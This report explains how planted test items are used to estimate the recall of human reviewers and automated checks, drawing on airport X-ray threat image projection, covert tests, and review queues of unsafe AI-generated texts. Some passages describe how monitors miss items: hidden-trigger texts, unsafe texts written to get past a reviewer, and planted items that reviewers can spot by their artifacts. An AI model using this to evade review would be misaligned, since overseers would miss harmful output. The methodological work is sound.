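GAO had also recommended that the TSA analyse the national results to improve training. According to GAO, the TSA reported in July 2017 that it had examined several months of data and considered TIP "an effective vigilance tool" but not useful for designing training, because the software inserts threats at random. It preferred to use intelligence about current threats, covert tests and dedicated image-interpretation sessions. The argument from randomness is weak because, although random insertion makes any single miss hard to interpret, the easy and hard combinations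 average out over many thousands of projections. The TSA could still have learned whether its officers miss knives more often than guns.

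## How is reviewer recall calculated from planted items?

Two divisions turn a reviewer's results on planted items into an estimate of what she has missed. If she catches k of m planted items, her measured recall is

r = k/m

The queue also holds an unknown number of real unsafe items, and she catches R of them. If she catches real items at the same rate as planted ones, R should be about r times the real total. Dividing R by r therefore gives an estimate of the total, and subtracting the items she caught leaves the ones she missed:

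total = R/r

missed = R/r − R = R(1 − r)/r

In the earlier queue of 100,000 texts, the reviewer flagged 60, and a second check confirmed that 20 of them were unsafe. Suppose the organisers had also planted 100 unsafe texts and she had flagged 80 of those. Her recall would be 0.8, so the estimated number of real unsafe texts would be 20/0.8 = 25, and she would have missed about five. If she had flagged only 10 of the planted texts, her recall would be 0.1, and the estimate would rise to 200, with about 180 missed.

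Programmers use the same estimator to estimate how many bugs are left in software. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977) credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces it to wildlife censuses.

The estimate assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch a real unsafe item as a planted one. Planted items can be more common than real ones, as long as they are equally easy to catch. If she catches 80% of planted texts but only 40% of real ones, her 20 real catches came from about 50 unsafe texts, and she missed about 30 rather than the five the formula estimates. The formula can also underestimate her recall if planted items are harder to catch, and Andrews (2005) found that faults planted in software by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

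### How precise is the estimate?

Even if the assumption holds, 100 planted texts are only a sample of the reviewer's work, and she might have caught 75 or 84 of another 100. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

The usual textbook 95% interval is r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/m), which gives 72% to 88% here. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this formula's intervals often contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. They contain it only 91% of the time with 100 trials and a true rate of 10.7%, and only 79% of the time with 592 trials and a true rate of 0.5%. The formula also fails badly when a reviewer catches everything. If she flags 50 of 50 planted texts, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 50 texts can't prove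 that her recall is perfect.

The Wilson interval, which Brown and colleagues recommend for small samples, avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(r + z²/2m ± z√(r(1 − r)/m + z²/4m²)) ÷ (1 + z²/m)

For 80 catches out of 100, this gives about 71% to 87%. For 50 out of 50, it gives 93% to 100%. Brown and colleagues suggest a method for more than 40 trials that is easier to do by hand and gives nearly the same answer. It adds two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses, then applies the textbook formula. Treating 80 out of 100 as 82 out of 104 also gives 71% to 87%.

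These limits also give a range for the number of real texts the reviewer missed. She caught 20, so she missed about eight if her recall is 71% and about three if it is 87%.

The range of three to eight missed texts still leaves out chance variation in the 20 catches. A reviewer whose recall is exactly 80% and who faces 25 unsafe texts will catch 16 to 23 of them about 95% of the time. Her 20 catches could easily have come from 22 unsafe texts, or from 30. Allowing for uncertainty in her recall as well as chance variation in her catches gives a 95% range of about one to 12 missed texts, if every recall and every total number of unsafe texts seemed equally plausible beforehand.

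All these intervals treat each planted text as an independent trial. That is wrong if the organisers made 100 texts by lightly rewording ten originals, because a reviewer who recognises one version will probably recognise the others. In the extreme case, the 100 texts give no more information about recall than ten would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole scientific papers instead of individual pairs, because many of the pairs it analyses come from the same paper. Organisers could resample whole groups of related texts in the same way.

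### When the reviewer finds nothing real

If the reviewer finds no real unsafe texts, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed texts, whether her recall is 80% or 10%. Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015) address the same problem in wildlife monitoring in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*. If searchers find no dead birds under a turbine, the turbine may have killed none, or the searchers may have missed the carcasses.

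An upper bound is more useful here than an estimate. Suppose that queues like this one contain λ unsafe texts on average, scattered independently. The reviewer then catches rλ of them on average, and her chance of catching none is e^(−rλ). This chance falls to 5% when rλ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on λ is about

3/r

With perfect recall, the bound of 3/r is the "rule of three" that statisticians use when an event never occurs in a trial. With r = 0.8, the bound is 3.75, so up to about four unsafe texts may remain after a review that found none. This count doesn't depend on the number of texts reviewed, n, but the rate of unsafe texts is at most 3/(rn), or about one in 27,000 for 100,000 texts.

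3/r is an upper limit on the average number of unsafe texts in queues of this kind, and that average is the figure to use when judging the model that wrote the texts. The limit for a single queue can be lower. If a queue held two unsafe texts, a reviewer with 80% recall would miss both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so more than one is unlikely. The two limits get closer as recall falls.

| Recall | Upper bound on the average per queue (3/r) | Most that could be in this queue and all escape with at least a 5% chance |
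|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 30 | 28 |

The bound should also be higher when recall is uncertain. A cautious approach is to replace r with the lower end of its Wilson interval. For 80 catches out of 100, this raises the bound only from 3.75 to 4.2. For 8 out of 10, the lower end is 49%, and the bound rises to about 6.

The effect is much larger when recall is low. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automatic quality check on a food-ordering chatbot with thorough human review of the same conversations. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people had confirmed, a recall of 22% with a Wilson interval of 6% to 55%. If a reviewer had this score on planted texts and found no real unsafe texts, 3/r would be about 14 at the measured recall but about 48 at the lower end of the interval. Huso and colleagues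 similarly found that uncertainty about the detection rate clearly affected their upper limit when the rate was below about 15%, but hardly mattered when it was above about 45%.

In another of Zhang and colleagues' batches, the check flagged none of 23 confirmed defects, so its recall could be anything from 0% to 14%. Because 3/r grows without limit as recall (r) approaches zero, finding no defects with a check like this puts no upper bound on the number that remain.

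### How many planted items are enough?

For a margin of error of h on either side, the number of planted items needed is roughly

m = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/h²

If recall is about 80%, a margin of ten percentage points takes 62 planted items, a margin of five takes 246, and a margin of two takes 1,537. Organisers who don't know what recall to expect can assume r = 0.5, the value that requires the most items, and plant 385 for a margin of five points.

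The number 385 also appears in advertising for software that searches documents in lawsuits. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) notes that sellers quote a "margin of error of ±5%" when they mean only that they used a random sample of 385 documents. It adds that such a sample doesn't measure recall to within 5%. Only the relevant documents in the sample help to measure recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample of the documents a search did not retrieve may contain no relevant ones, which makes the search's recall look perfect. Planted texts avoid this problem because all of them are unsafe.

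A large enough random sample does work, but it takes a lot of reading. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, aim to estimate what share of the posts a platform has passed are harmful, to within 20% of the true share. If that share is one in 1,000, people have to read about 96,000 posts. In a test where 4.1% of the passed comments were toxic, Wei and colleagues reduced the reading by up to half by using a classifier to group comments by likely toxicity and sampling each group separately. This still takes far more reading than planting does, but it doesn't require assuming that planted posts resemble real ones, because the sample consists of real posts.

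When few items are planted, finding one more or one fewer of them can change the estimate a lot. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, someone plants 20 bugs in a program, and a programmer who doesn't know which bugs were planted finds 25 in all. If six of the 25 were planted, the program had an estimated total of about 63 bugs of its own. If five were planted, the estimate is 80, and if four were, it is 105.

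The table shows how the ranges narrow for a reviewer who catches 80% of the planted texts and finds 20 real ones. The last column allows for chance variation in the number of real texts found.

| Planted texts | Caught | 95% interval for recall | 95% range for real texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 0 to 25 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 1 to 14 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 1 to 12 |
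| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 1 to 11 |

Increasing the number of planted texts from 100 to 1,000 makes the recall estimate much more precise but hardly narrows the range for missed texts, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 20 real catches. About 100 planted texts are therefore enough to estimate how many missed texts remain in one queue, but organisers need more to compare two reviewers or detect a small decline in recall over time.

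Planting more items can't make up for planted items that don't resemble the real ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about an automatic scorer whose error rates were estimated from 288 checked examples. A larger set would narrow the interval, but the correction for scorer errors would still depend on the scorer having the same error rates on the material it is meant to judge.

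### Recall for each type of harm

Measuring recall for each type of harm requires a separate sample of planted items for each type. If the 100 planted texts were 70 openly harmful instructions, 20 pieces of insecure code and 10 pages of false medical advice, and the reviewer caught 80 overall, that total would not be enough to calculate recall for each type.

| Type | Planted texts caught | Recall (95% interval) | Real texts caught | Real texts missed |
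|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 66 of 70 | 94% (86% to 98%) | 16 | about 1 |
| Insecure code | 12 of 20 | 60% (39% to 78%) | 4 | about 3 |
| False medical advice | 2 of 10 | 20% (6% to 51%) | 0 | up to about 15 |

The overall calculation still gives five missed texts. But the reviewer catches little false medical advice and found no unplanted pages of it, so by the 3/r bound there could be up to about 15 such pages. If her recall on them is really 6%, the bound is more than 50.

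To measure recall to within five percentage points for each of four types of harm, organisers would need almost 1,000 planted texts in total if recall is near 80%, and about 1,500 if it is near 50%. Adding that many to a queue of 100,000 raises the prevalence of unsafe items to at least 1%. Planting at that rate is the design for keeping reviewers alert, and the queue no longer resembles the conditions under which the organisers wanted to measure recall.

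They could instead plant a few texts in each queue and combine the results. Fifty a week would give 400 in eight weeks. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend aggregating airport data for the same reason. But the combined figure is an average, so a reviewer who was excellent in the first month and careless in the second would get a middling score.

### Why planted safe items are needed too

A reviewer can reach 100% recall on planted items by flagging everything, and about 50% by flagging half the texts at random. Her recall therefore means little without her false-alarm rate, as with the airport screeners.

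Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when recall is low. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter that removed only 33% of toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95% because most comments were harmless and the filter didn't remove them.

When a second checker examines every flag, the organisers can work out the false-alarm rate from the real texts. In the example it is 40 out of 99,975, or 0.04%. The checker also makes the simple formula R/r possible, because R counts only confirmed catches. If nobody checks the flags, the organisers need a more general formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to AI models that grade answers. With F for the share of texts flagged and f for the false-alarm rate, it is

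share unsafe = (F − f)/(r − f)

If there are no false alarms, this reduces to F/r, the simple formula expressed as a share. In the example, F is 0.06%, f is 0.04% and r is 80%, which gives 0.025%, or 25 texts, as before.

This works well when what you're counting is common. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model marks 30% of answers as correct, and about 200 answers that people have also graded are enough for an interval less than ten points wide.

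When unsafe texts are rare, however, the organisers would have to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If f were 0.05% instead of 0.04%, the estimate would fall from 25 unsafe texts to about 13. If the organisers planted 1,000 safe texts and the reviewer flagged none, her false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. That rate would mean 300 false alarms in a queue where she raised only 60 flags. Even planting 20,000 safe texts would leave a margin of about 35 either way on an estimate of 25, and it would take far more work than checking the 60 flags.

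The formula also becomes unreliable when a reviewer flags safe texts almost as often as unsafe ones, because the denominator, r − f, is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable in this case and the intervals can widen sharply.

Planted safe items are instead useful for testing whether the reviewer can tell unsafe texts from safe ones that look like them. A false-alarm rate of 0.04% is weak evidence that she can, because most of the queue is easy to pass. She might be flagging every page about medicines, or every text in the slightly odd style of the planted items, and either habit could give her a high recall score.

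To check whether a reviewer is responding to the harm or to the topic or style, the organisers can plant a safe partner for each unsafe text, such as the same login page with the security hole closed, or the same page about a medicine with the correct dose. They should put the two versions in different queues or give them to different reviewers, so that nobody can find the error by comparing them. If a reviewer flags 80 of 100 unsafe texts and five of 100 safe partners, she is mostly responding to the harm. If she flags 70 of the partners, she is mostly responding to the topic or style. The false-alarm rate on the partners also needs a confidence interval, which is about 2% to 11% for five out of 100.

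## Do planted-item scores predict detection of real threats?

Dividing a reviewer's real catches by her measured recall works only if she catches real unsafe items at the same rate as planted ones. Airports can check this roughly with covert tests, which use real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared four years of TIP scores at one European airport with the results of about 1,180 covert tests. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items, but screeners as a group caught a smaller share of real items than of projected ones. A TIP score is a reasonable guide to which screeners are better, but it overstates the share of real items they catch.

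### How consistent is a screener's score?

A screener who happens to get easy images in spring and hard ones in autumn will score differently in the two seasons even if her skill hasn't changed. If this kind of luck explains most of the difference between screeners' scores, the scores can't predict much.

The usual model treats each screener's score as her true score plus a random error. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores across screeners that comes from differences in their true scores:

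reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between screeners and 20% is error.

True scores can't be observed, so Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by the split-half method. They sorted each screener's projections from a half-year by date and time, paired neighbouring ones, and randomly split each pair between two groups, so both groups covered the same months. They then calculated each screener's recall in each group and correlated the two results across all screeners. To reduce the influence of any one split, they repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

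This correlation is the reliability of a score based on only half of the projections, and a score based on all of them is more reliable. The *Spearman–Brown formula* makes the adjustment. If a score has reliability r₁, a score based on k times as many projections has reliability

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Averaging over k times as many projections divides the error variance by k and leaves the true variance unchanged, so reliability rises. If two halves of 50 projections correlate at 0.54, for example, the reliability for all 100 is 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or 0.70. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.7 times as many projections, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many.

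The formula comes from the theory of standardised tests, so it might not have worked at an airport, where each projection lands in a different bag, the image library changes, and screeners may improve during the half-year. To check, Buser and colleagues took the reliability they had measured with 25 projections per half and used the formula to predict reliability for numbers between 5 and 50. The predictions closely matched the measured values in all eight half-years.

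| Reliability wanted | Projections needed per screener, first half-year | Eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. 25% of screeners had too few projections in the first half-year for their scores to reach 0.8. In the eighth half-year, 82% had too few, partly because more of them were working part-time in other areas or on machines outside the study.

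### Why did better scores become less informative?

The number of projections needed doubled over a period in which the screeners' average recall on projected threats rose. That average was below 90% in the first five half-years. As more screeners get close to 100%, their scores have less room to differ, which is called a *ceiling effect*.

Suppose screeners' true recall averages 80% with a standard deviation of six percentage points, and each screener gets 100 projections. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of four points, so reliability is 36 / (36 + 16), or about 0.7. If average recall rises to 95% and the standard deviation shrinks to two points, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, but reliability also falls, to about 0.46. Buser and colleagues found the same pattern. The error in individual scores fell, but the differences between screeners fell more, so more precise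 scores can still be less reliable for ranking screeners.

Twenty years earlier, Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same ceiling when they correlated screeners' recall on odd days with their recall on even days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. They did not apply the Spearman–Brown formula, which would raise 0.33 to about 0.5. Correlations between successive months or groups of months were somewhat higher, but none exceeded 0.58. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 with six months or more.

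Hofer and Schwaninger offered two explanations for the gap. Recall for cabin baggage was already very high and varied little between people, while the checked baggage library was harder. Checked baggage screeners also saw prepared bags instead of random combinations, so luck affected their scores less.

The two groups' preparation may also have mattered. For several weeks before the measurement began, the cabin screeners had worked with the same image library later used to score them, while the checked baggage screeners had practised on different images. Hofer and Schwaninger thought that most cabin screeners had reached the ceiling during those weeks, and some may have done so by remembering the images.

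The same doubt applies to the rise in scores at Buser and colleagues' airport. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, through experience, training or better recruitment, or they may have become familiar with the projected objects. A screener who stayed for all four years and had the average 345 projections per half-year would have seen about 2,760 projections, drawn from two libraries of about 250 objects each. Even allowing for some replacement of objects, she would have seen each one around four or five times. Buser and colleagues could not use their data to separate the effect of skill from that of familiarity.

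An airport could try to separate familiarity from skill by adding new images that experts had judged as hard as the old ones. If experienced screeners missed more of the new images than the old ones, familiarity would explain at least part of the rise in their TIP scores. If their recall on equally difficult covert tests had also risen, that would suggest that their skill had improved.

### Comparing scores with covert tests

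Buser and colleagues used only covert tests in which the item was hidden in cabin baggage, not on the body. They matched each test with the screener's average TIP score over the six months before and the six months after it. Their regression accounted for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine, and the fact that most screeners had more than one test.

A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding the item. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of about 1.25 to 1.72, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Average recall in the covert tests was 79%, or odds of about 3.8 to 1. Multiplying or dividing those odds by 1.46 gives recall of about 85% (still missing about one item in seven) for a screener one standard deviation above average and 72% for one standard deviation below. This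 difference is useful for deciding whom to train.

Buser and colleagues report some figures inconsistently. The number of covert tests is 1,184 or 1,194, the number of screeners is 468 or 474, and the counts by item type add up to 1,483. The odds ratio is 1.463 in their results table but 1.481 in the text. This report uses the table's figure, which matches the coefficient printed beside it. These differences are too small to change the conclusion about the scores.

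The TIP scores included projections from after each test, so they did not strictly forecast the test results. The airport discussed the outcome with the screeners involved, and someone who had just missed a gun might well have been more careful for a while. This would have raised the TIP scores of people who failed, making the association look weaker than it was.

A more serious limitation is that neither measure counts false alarms, so the association between them could come from differences in sensitivity, criterion, or both. In her doctoral dissertation, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) points out that this distinction has little immediate importance for security, since the threat is found either way. It does matter for training and for the number of bags staff have to search.

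### A weaker result from the United States

Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) had already compared TIP scores with covert-test results in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, although their main question was whether a 72-image test on a tablet could predict how well TSA officers performed at work. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another, and concluded that the validity of TIP scores was still unclear. They declared on their 2017 conference poster of the same title that two of them co-owned a company that predicts and assesses aviation security performance. That interest is most relevant to their favourable result for the tablet test.

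Screeners take too few covert tests to get reliable individual scores, which could explain why the correlation was only 0.31. At Buser and colleagues' airport, the average screener had about 2.5 covert tests in four years. Suppose screeners' true recall on these tests averages 79%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. The reliability of scores based on 2.5 tests each would then be only about 0.09, and even a perfect measure of true recall would correlate with them at about 0.3. If the American officers had similarly few tests, the lack of a correlation in one data set is weak evidence that TIP scores are invalid.

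Buser and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling more than a thousand test results and analysing each one separately. Their result is stronger evidence for a link, but it comes from one airport, and the American data give reason to repeat the study elsewhere.

### Why a 90% score doesn't mean 90% recall

Recall was higher on projected threats than in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of actual threats, which are harder to detect on average. They suggest that unrealistic projections may contribute to the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

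Suppose a group of screeners averages 90% on projections and 79% in covert tests. That 11-point drop more than doubles the miss rate, from 10% to 21%. If the group has found 20 real threats, the formula R(1 − r)/r gives about two missed threats at 90% recall and about five at 79%.

The 79% figure depends heavily on which tests the airport chose to run, so it can't be treated as the true recall. The airport's quality control team graded the tests by difficulty. For guns at one set of checkpoints, Buser and colleagues' regression implies that an average screener finds about 82% in the easiest tests, 61% in the middle grade and 35% in the hardest. If the airport had run more of the hardest tests, the same screeners would have had much lower overall recall.

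Moving from the easiest difficulty grade to the middle one cuts the odds of detection by about as much as a drop of almost three standard deviations in TIP score, so how well someone hides a gun seems to matter more than which screener is looking for it. The effect of difficulty may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team reassessed each test after it was over, and an item that a screener has missed may look harder in hindsight.

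Planted-item scores can rank screeners correctly even when they don't give an accurate recall figure for real threats. If real items are harder than planted ones for everyone, every screener's recall falls, but the better screeners can still be better. A manager can use the scores to decide who needs help, or to compare two shifts that get the same images, but she can't use them directly to estimate how many real threats got through.

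### The American failures of 2015

The best-known covert-test result suggests a much lower figure than 79%. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Government officials confirmed the 67-of-70 figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Three catches in 70 would be a recall of 4%, with a Wilson interval of about 1.5% to 12%.

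That figure describes the whole checkpoint, not just the people reading X-ray images. In one test, officers missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back when they patted him down after a metal detector went off. That failure involved no bag and no X-ray screener. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as the department's Inspector General, Roth (2015) explained that the tests covered the checkpoint as a whole rather than its separate parts, and that the failures lay in technology and procedures as well as human error. In later testimony, *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) said they tested the checkpoint and Automated Target Recognition, the software that marks suspicious areas on body scans.

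The detailed results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 70 items were in bags or how many of those the X-ray screener missed. Without that breakdown, the result neither confirms nor contradicts a TIP score, since a screener might catch 90% of real bombs in bags while most bombs taped to people's backs get through.

Accounts of the testers also differ. Fishel and colleagues described "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system, and recalled that a former head of the TSA had called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. Roth told Congress that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. If he was right, the result is more worrying, because the screeners missed items hidden by amateurs rather than experts. Roth also put the number of airports at eight, not the dozens given in the first reports.

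A source quoted in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%. The drop from 95% can show that screeners improved only if the two rounds used equally difficult tests. The TSA's *Covert Testing* says testers devise harder tests once officers begin to find the old ones consistently. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means the catch rate can stay flat or fall while officers get better.

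### Why airports still need covert tests

The 2015 tests exposed failures that projected images could not have revealed, because covert tests also measure whether someone finds the item in the bag. If a screener spots 80% of real bombs on the X-ray and the colleague who searches the bags finds 75% of those, the checkpoint stops only 60% of the bombs. The screener's TIP score would be the same however badly her colleague searched. Covert tests can also cover pat-downs, which TIP leaves out.

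The other advantage of covert tests is realism. In *Covert testing at airports*, Wetter, Hardmeier and Hofer (2008) analysed 14 months of tests at a large European airport and considered closeness to real conditions the main benefit of covert testing. Items in covert tests have no projection artifacts, and the tests keep screeners expecting real threats.

But covert tests are scarce. Buser and colleagues had about a thousand projections for every covert test. Two or three covert tests per screener are too few to rank individuals fairly. Pooled across an airport, about 300 tests a year would estimate overall recall to within roughly five percentage points either way, if the results were independent and the mix of tests stayed the same. An airport can therefore use projections to compare its screeners, and covert tests to find out how much projection scores overstate recall on the kinds of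 item used in those tests.

This works only if the covert tests are sound, which is not guaranteed. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) describes two TSA offices that ran them. One had a new process that produced good-quality results. The other, which tested whether officers followed procedures, had not been able to ensure the quality of its results. GAO checked that office's tests by comparing detection rates when airport staff ran them with the rates when headquarters staff ran the same tests. It used about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from early 2018, and the detection rates are classified. The same office chose its test scenarios largely by professional judgement instead of using the TSA's assessments of which threats were most likely. A detection rate from such tests may be accurate for those scenarios but still be a poor guide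 to how well officers detect the threats their airport is most likely to face.

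## How do unrepresentative planted items mislead?

Suppose a review queue contains 200 real unsafe texts. Sixty (30%) are blatant, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 140 are subtle, and she catches 40% of them. She therefore catches 57 blatant texts and 56 subtle ones, or 113 in total, and misses 87, so her recall is 56.5%.

The organisers plant 100 unsafe texts to measure her recall. Blatant texts are quicker to write, so 90 of the 100 are blatant. She catches each kind at the same rate as before, so her measured recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. Dividing her 113 real catches by 0.895 gives about 126 unsafe texts. The organisers conclude that she missed about 13, when she missed 87.

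Each planted text here is exactly as hard to catch as a real text of its kind, so the error in measured recall comes entirely from planting too many blatant ones.

### Correcting the mix

Organisers can correct for a wrong mix if they score each type separately. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each type, weighted by the share w of real unsafe items that belong to it:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

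With the true weights of 30% and 70%, this gives the correct recall of 56.5%. But the organisers don't know the true weights. They could sort the reviewer's 113 catches by type and weight blatant texts at about half, their share of the catches. That share is too high because she catches a larger proportion of blatant texts than of the others. The resulting estimates are a recall of 68% and only 54 missed texts, which is still far too few.

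Dividing the catches of each type by the recall on that type and adding the results gives a better estimate. That gives 57/0.95 = 60 blatant texts and 56/0.40 = 140 subtle ones, for the correct total of 200. So the planted items don't need the same mix as the real ones, as long as someone can sort the real catches into the same types and there are enough planted items of each type.

Ten planted subtle texts are too few to estimate the reviewer's recall on that type precisely. If she catches four of them, the 95% interval for her recall runs from 17% to 69%, and she could have missed anywhere from about 25 to 280 real subtle texts. If the organisers had planted 50 texts of each type and she had caught 20 of the subtle ones, the range would be about 50 to 150. (Both ranges leave out chance variation in the 56 real subtle texts she caught.) Easy texts take the least effort to produce, but extra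 planted items are most useful for the types she often misses.

The airport library that consisted mostly of bombs has the same weakness. Buser and colleagues' regression of covert-test results implies that an average screener at one set of checkpoints finds about 83% of bombs in the easiest tests but 69% of knives. If most of the real prohibited items at an airport were knives, a score based mainly on bombs would be too high.

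### Planted items that are too easy for their type

Reweighting doesn't help when planted items are easier to catch than real items of the same type. If the reviewer caught 60% of the planted subtle texts but only 40% of the real ones, the organisers would estimate that she missed 40 unsafe texts in total, which is still less than half the true number.

The same object can be easy or hard to find depending on how it lies in a bag. Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners*, tested 134 screeners and 134 novices on X-ray images of eight guns and eight knives, each shown for four seconds. The weapons appeared from an easy angle or rotated, with little or much overlap from other objects, and in loosely or tightly packed bags. All three factors strongly affected detection, and experience only slightly reduced their effects.

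Data from real screening work gave a similar result for two of the three. Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues analysed 16,329 projected threats that about 700 screeners had inspected at a large European airport in 2007 (*The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*). Detection depended most on how hard the object was to recognize from the angle shown, followed by overlap. The share of the bag that was opaque had a small effect, and clutter had no detectable effect.

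The two studies may disagree about clutter because they measured it differently. The earlier one compared bags chosen to be simple or complex, while the later one calculated clutter from each image with a formula. The later team acknowledged that the formula might be at fault. In a further test with 200 screeners, their clutter measure again had almost no correlation with detection (0.05, compared with 0.58 for overlap).

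The software chooses a projected weapon's angle and overlap with other items at random, whereas a smuggler can choose them to hide the weapon. A projected gun may therefore be easier to find, on average, than the same gun packed by a smuggler. The later team said it was unclear how well their own projection scores reflect threats deliberately hidden in difficult bags. Position can matter in text too. A harmful instruction in the opening paragraph is much easier to find than the same instruction on the ninth page of a long worked solution.

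An item can also be hard because the reviewer doesn't know what it looks like. *Aviation Security Screeners* describes a second test, with items such as gas sprays and switchblade knives, which can look like pens on an X-ray. The items appeared from easy angles for up to ten seconds, so a miss probably meant the person didn't recognize the object. Screeners outperformed novices by much more on this test than on the one with familiar guns and knives. A library of familiar objects in awkward positions tests how well screeners search but hardly tests whether they recognize unusual threats.

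### Types that are missing from the library

Planted items provide no information about types the library doesn't contain. Let u be the share of real unsafe items that belong to those types, s the reviewer's recall on them, and r her recall on all the others, correctly weighted. Her overall recall is then

(1 − u)r + us

Since s could be anything from 0 to 1, her overall recall could be anything from (1 − u)r to (1 − u)r + u.

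Suppose the queue also contains 50 texts with hidden triggers, and the library has none. There are now 250 unsafe texts, so u is 20%. If the reviewer catches none of the 50, her recall is 113 out of 250, or 45.2%. If she catches all of them, her recall is 163 out of 250, or 65.2%. The difference between the lowest and highest possible recall always equals u, and planting more texts of the types already in the library doesn't reduce it.

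The organisers don't know u either. If the reviewer catches one text with a hidden trigger, the organisers learn that the library has a gap, but not how many other such texts she missed. If she catches none, the queue may contain none, or she may be unable to spot them.

These gaps are especially likely when the organisers build a library from unsafe items that reviewers caught in the past. This is a tempting source, because the items are real and somebody has already confirmed that they are unsafe. But an item that a reviewer is likely to catch is also more likely to end up in the library. If catch probabilities across all real items have a mean of μ and a variance of σ², the average recall on a library drawn from past catches is

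μ + σ²/μ

Recall measured on the library can't be lower than the true recall, μ, and the gap grows as items vary more in difficulty. For the original 200 texts, μ is 0.565 and σ² is about 0.064, so recall on the library would be about 68%. If the queue also contained 50 texts with hidden triggers that nobody catches, true recall would fall to 45%. None of these texts would enter the library, so measured recall would still be 68%.

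Dividing the results by type corrects for the extra blatant texts in such a library, but not for types with no planted items. To find those missing types, organisers need a source that doesn't depend on the same reviewers' catches. Specialists could slowly search a sample of the texts that reviewers passed, or people could write new unsafe texts designed to get past a reviewer. Neither method guarantees that the library includes every type.

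Later maintenance can also make a library less representative. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that airports consider removing the easiest and hardest images. This helps airports rank screeners, but if many real threats are very hard to find, removing the hardest images makes measured recall too high.

The software can have a similar effect by accident. In the 2007 data, Schwaninger and colleagues found signs that failed projections were removing some kinds of bag, such as small ones, from the sample.

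### How realistic are projected threats?

A planted item may also show signs of having been planted. Bassetti's *Airport security contradictions* (2017) draws on two years of fieldwork at an Italian airport. Other researchers cite it for the observation that screeners recognize some projected threats because they look artificial.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* measures how common faults are in projected images. The researchers interviewed nine screeners about the faults they had noticed at work, then had 51 other screeners rate 600 projected images from the X-ray machines at their own airport. At least 12 people rated each image on a seven-point scale, and an image counted as having a fault if its average rating rounded to five or more. The sample included extra images that screeners had missed at work, and the researchers corrected the percentages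 for this.

Two kinds of visual artifact are common in planted threats. In a *placement artifact*, the threat seems to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In an *alignment artifact*, it lies at an odd angle to everything around it, as when a bomb is tilted among neatly packed flat objects. An *unrealistic scenario* is a separate problem. It shows a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse, even though the image may have no visual fault.

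| Fault | Images of bags | Images of trays with loose items | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
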